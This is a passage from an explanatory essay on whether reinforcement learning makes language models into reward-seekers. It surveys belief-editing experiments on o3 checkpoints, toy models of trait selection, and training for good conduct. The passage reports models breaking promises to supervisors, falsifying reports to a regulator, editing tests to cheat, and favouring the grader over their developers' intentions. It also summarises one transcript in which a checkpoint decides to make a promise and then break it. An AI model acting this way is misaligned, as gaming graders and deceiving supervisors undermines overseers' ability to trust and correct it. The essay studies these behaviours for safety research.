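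In the standard model of an agent, this changes the world-model but not the goal. It is like telling two drivers who took the same road yesterday that the hospital and the football ground have swapped places. They will now take different roads if they were going to different destinations.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, each to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of coding tasks. The unmodified model had already leaned that way.

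They then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the RL run that produced OpenAI's o3, which trained the model for capability and included no safety training. For each checkpoint they made 36 fine-tuned copies, covering three matters of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, leadership and European Union law. Averaged across 14 sets of tasks, the models' tendency to favor the grader grew over the run. Their balance between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. This counts against the idea that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the documents, since that should have affected all the pairings. The growth was clear in short programming problems but mixed in two of the other main sets of tasks.

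### Promises kept and broken

Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't complete its coding task without it. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

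| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

Both checkpoints broke fewer promises in the right-hand column, where a model that followed its developers would have broken more. Changing the belief changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one.

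The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty then made it far more honest than the early checkpoint. Anyone who saw only the copy that had learned this might have thought that further RL had improved the model's character.

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure, reasoned that its answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass, and decided to make the promise and break it. In a second test, a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The belief about the grader again had a small effect on the early checkpoint and a large one on the late checkpoint.

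Both checkpoints come from the same run, so the quality of the pretrained model can't explain why one is so much more sensitive to its grader. Two models could also assign the same probabilities to every transcript in their training data, and so have the same code length for it, yet give different answers after reading these documents. Training compares what models do given their current beliefs, so a difference in what they would do given other beliefs has no effect on training until those beliefs arise.

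Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include pursuing reward either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two, or show whether the model is portraying a character who exploits its grader. The increase during RL suggests that training strengthened the tendency, whatever its origin.

In tests designed to reveal this tendency, the early and late checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned one.

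### Training a model to cheat

As a further check, Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained with RL on programming tasks that let them learn to cheat by editing the tests. They measured how much the models' choice between two ways of writing a Python loop depended on which one the grader was said to prefer. In short programming problems, the average shift towards the grader's stated preference was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

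The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the cheating models seem to have acquired a broader interest in what graders want, not only a habit of editing tests. Redwood's researchers had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b picked up reward-seeking more readily than Kimi K2.5. The figures of 33 and 86 concern one matter of style in one set of tasks. Other results mostly pointed the same way, but Kimi's were unclear in the test about promises.

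Højmark and colleagues list several limitations of their work. Most of the tasks were short and simple, unlike the long projects where reward-seeking would do the most damage. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during RL comes from a single run of one family of models. An authority they didn't test, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might have had more influence than the grader. The invented documents may also have been more convincing about some parties than others, although this can't easily explain a change between checkpoints. Models didn't always recall the documents in complicated tasks, and future models might notice that someone had altered their beliefs.

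They also had to adjust the method many times before it worked reliably, so a negative result is hard to interpret. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a training course project, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Either RL did not make Olmo a reward-seeker or the documents failed to change the beliefs that mattered. If RL did not make Olmo a reward-seeker, then RL doesn't always have this result, which is what we would expect from Turner's argument.

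### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to examine when training would produce reward-seeking rather than habits that merely earn reward. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about the grader and those that don't. Each approach has its own success rate, which improves with practice and can in principle reach the maximum. The model gets more practice at the approach it uses more often.

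With only one kind of task, reasoning about the grader spreads only while it works better than the ordinary approach. In the earlier example, the habit started in 1% of attempts and its odds grew by a factor of 1.2 per round. It would stop at about 6% of attempts if the ordinary approach caught up after 10 rounds, and at 99% if that took 50 rounds. Reasoning about the grader can also become the main approach without an initial advantage if the model gets better at it quickly enough.

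Adding more kinds of task can favour strategies that work on many of them, because what a model learns on one task may help on others. Suppose a training run has 10,000 attempts, split evenly between kinds of task. With 5 kinds, the model has 2,000 attempts in which to practise a trick that works for only one kind, but with 1,000 kinds it has only 10. Asking what the grader will check could be useful in all 10,000 attempts, however many kinds there are. This resembles the 2019 argument that varied tasks favour search over stored rules.

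In the toy model, a habit that starts out rarer needs a greater variety of environments to take over. Each tenfold cut in its starting probability multiplies the number of environments needed by roughly the same factor. Making reward-seeking rare before RL would delay it, but enough variety could still bring it out. The result also held in simulations where the environments differed from one another, provided that reasoning about the grader gave an advantage on average and carried over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills did.

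The essay calls some of its assumptions strong and unrealistic, including that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help a model that is reasoning about its grader. Commenters raised two further difficulties. The essay's model doesn't account for the effort of learning a skill, although a network might not learn about graders if it also had to master each task. Arithmetic also carries over between tasks very well but has nothing to do with reward.

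That last objection limits what variety can explain. Varied training should favour any strategy that works in nearly every task, including reading instructions carefully and trying to do what the developers intended. If the reward matched their intentions in every task, this honest strategy would be as general as reward-seeking and earn as much reward. Reward-seeking earns more only where the reward departs from those intentions, such as in a task with a faulty test. More varied training probably brings more such faults, because developers have more graders to get right.

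A compression argument can be made here too, since "do what the grader rewards" is a much shorter rule than a list of a thousand tricks. This argument comes closer to identifying a goal than the one in the maze example, where every destination took the same number of bits. But the rule is short because it omits the details of what the grader rewards. The late o3 checkpoint, for example, became honest or dishonest depending on what it had learned about its reward. "Do what the developers intend" is about as short, so length gives little reason to expect one rule over the other.

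*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, was published by Apollo on 3 December 2026 and offers a more general framework. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal way to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several RL set-ups. They hope these measurements will give researchers a common way to test the informal arguments about why traits spread, and let developers act on the cause of a bad trait.

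Even if reward-seeking becomes common, it needn't lead to scheming. *Physics of RL* treats reward-seeking as a necessary condition for deceptive alignment. One commenter disagreed, imagining an AI system that is supposed to promote dumbbells but has learned to promote dumbbells with arms attached. The system might behave well just because good behavior leads to more dumbbells with arms, without ever thinking about reward. Another commenter replied that a system trying to protect its goals from RL would have to reason about how RL works, although a system that feared only a bad evaluation before release would not.

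### Rewarding good conduct

RL can also spread traits that developers want. In June 2026 OpenAI reported adding a small amount of training on beneficial traits to a broader, realistic post-training mix. The model became more truthful, more open to correction and more transparent. It also did better on dozens of public and internal evaluations, including tests of cheating on tasks, deception, harmful advice and mental health. The improvement extended to tasks and graders not used in training, even when all the examples of good conduct came from a single field. The model was also harder to steer towards harm.

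This is the counterpart of emergent misalignment. OpenAI's result is compatible with the o3 result because the o3 checkpoints had no safety training. Together they suggest that RL's effect on a model's motives depends on what the graders reward, and that a fairly small part of the training can have a wide effect.

The improved model's goals are harder to determine. A model that had come to value honesty would do well in these evaluations, but so would a capable reward-seeker that could guess what evaluators were looking for. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may only teach such a model more about what its graders reward. Success with unfamiliar graders doesn't rule out reward-seeking, since evaluators mostly want the same things. Resistance to harmful steering is better evidence of a lasting change, but a reward-seeker that expected graders to penalize harm would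 resist too. A more direct test would teach the improved model that its grader now rewards deception while its developers still want honesty, and check whether it keeps its promises.
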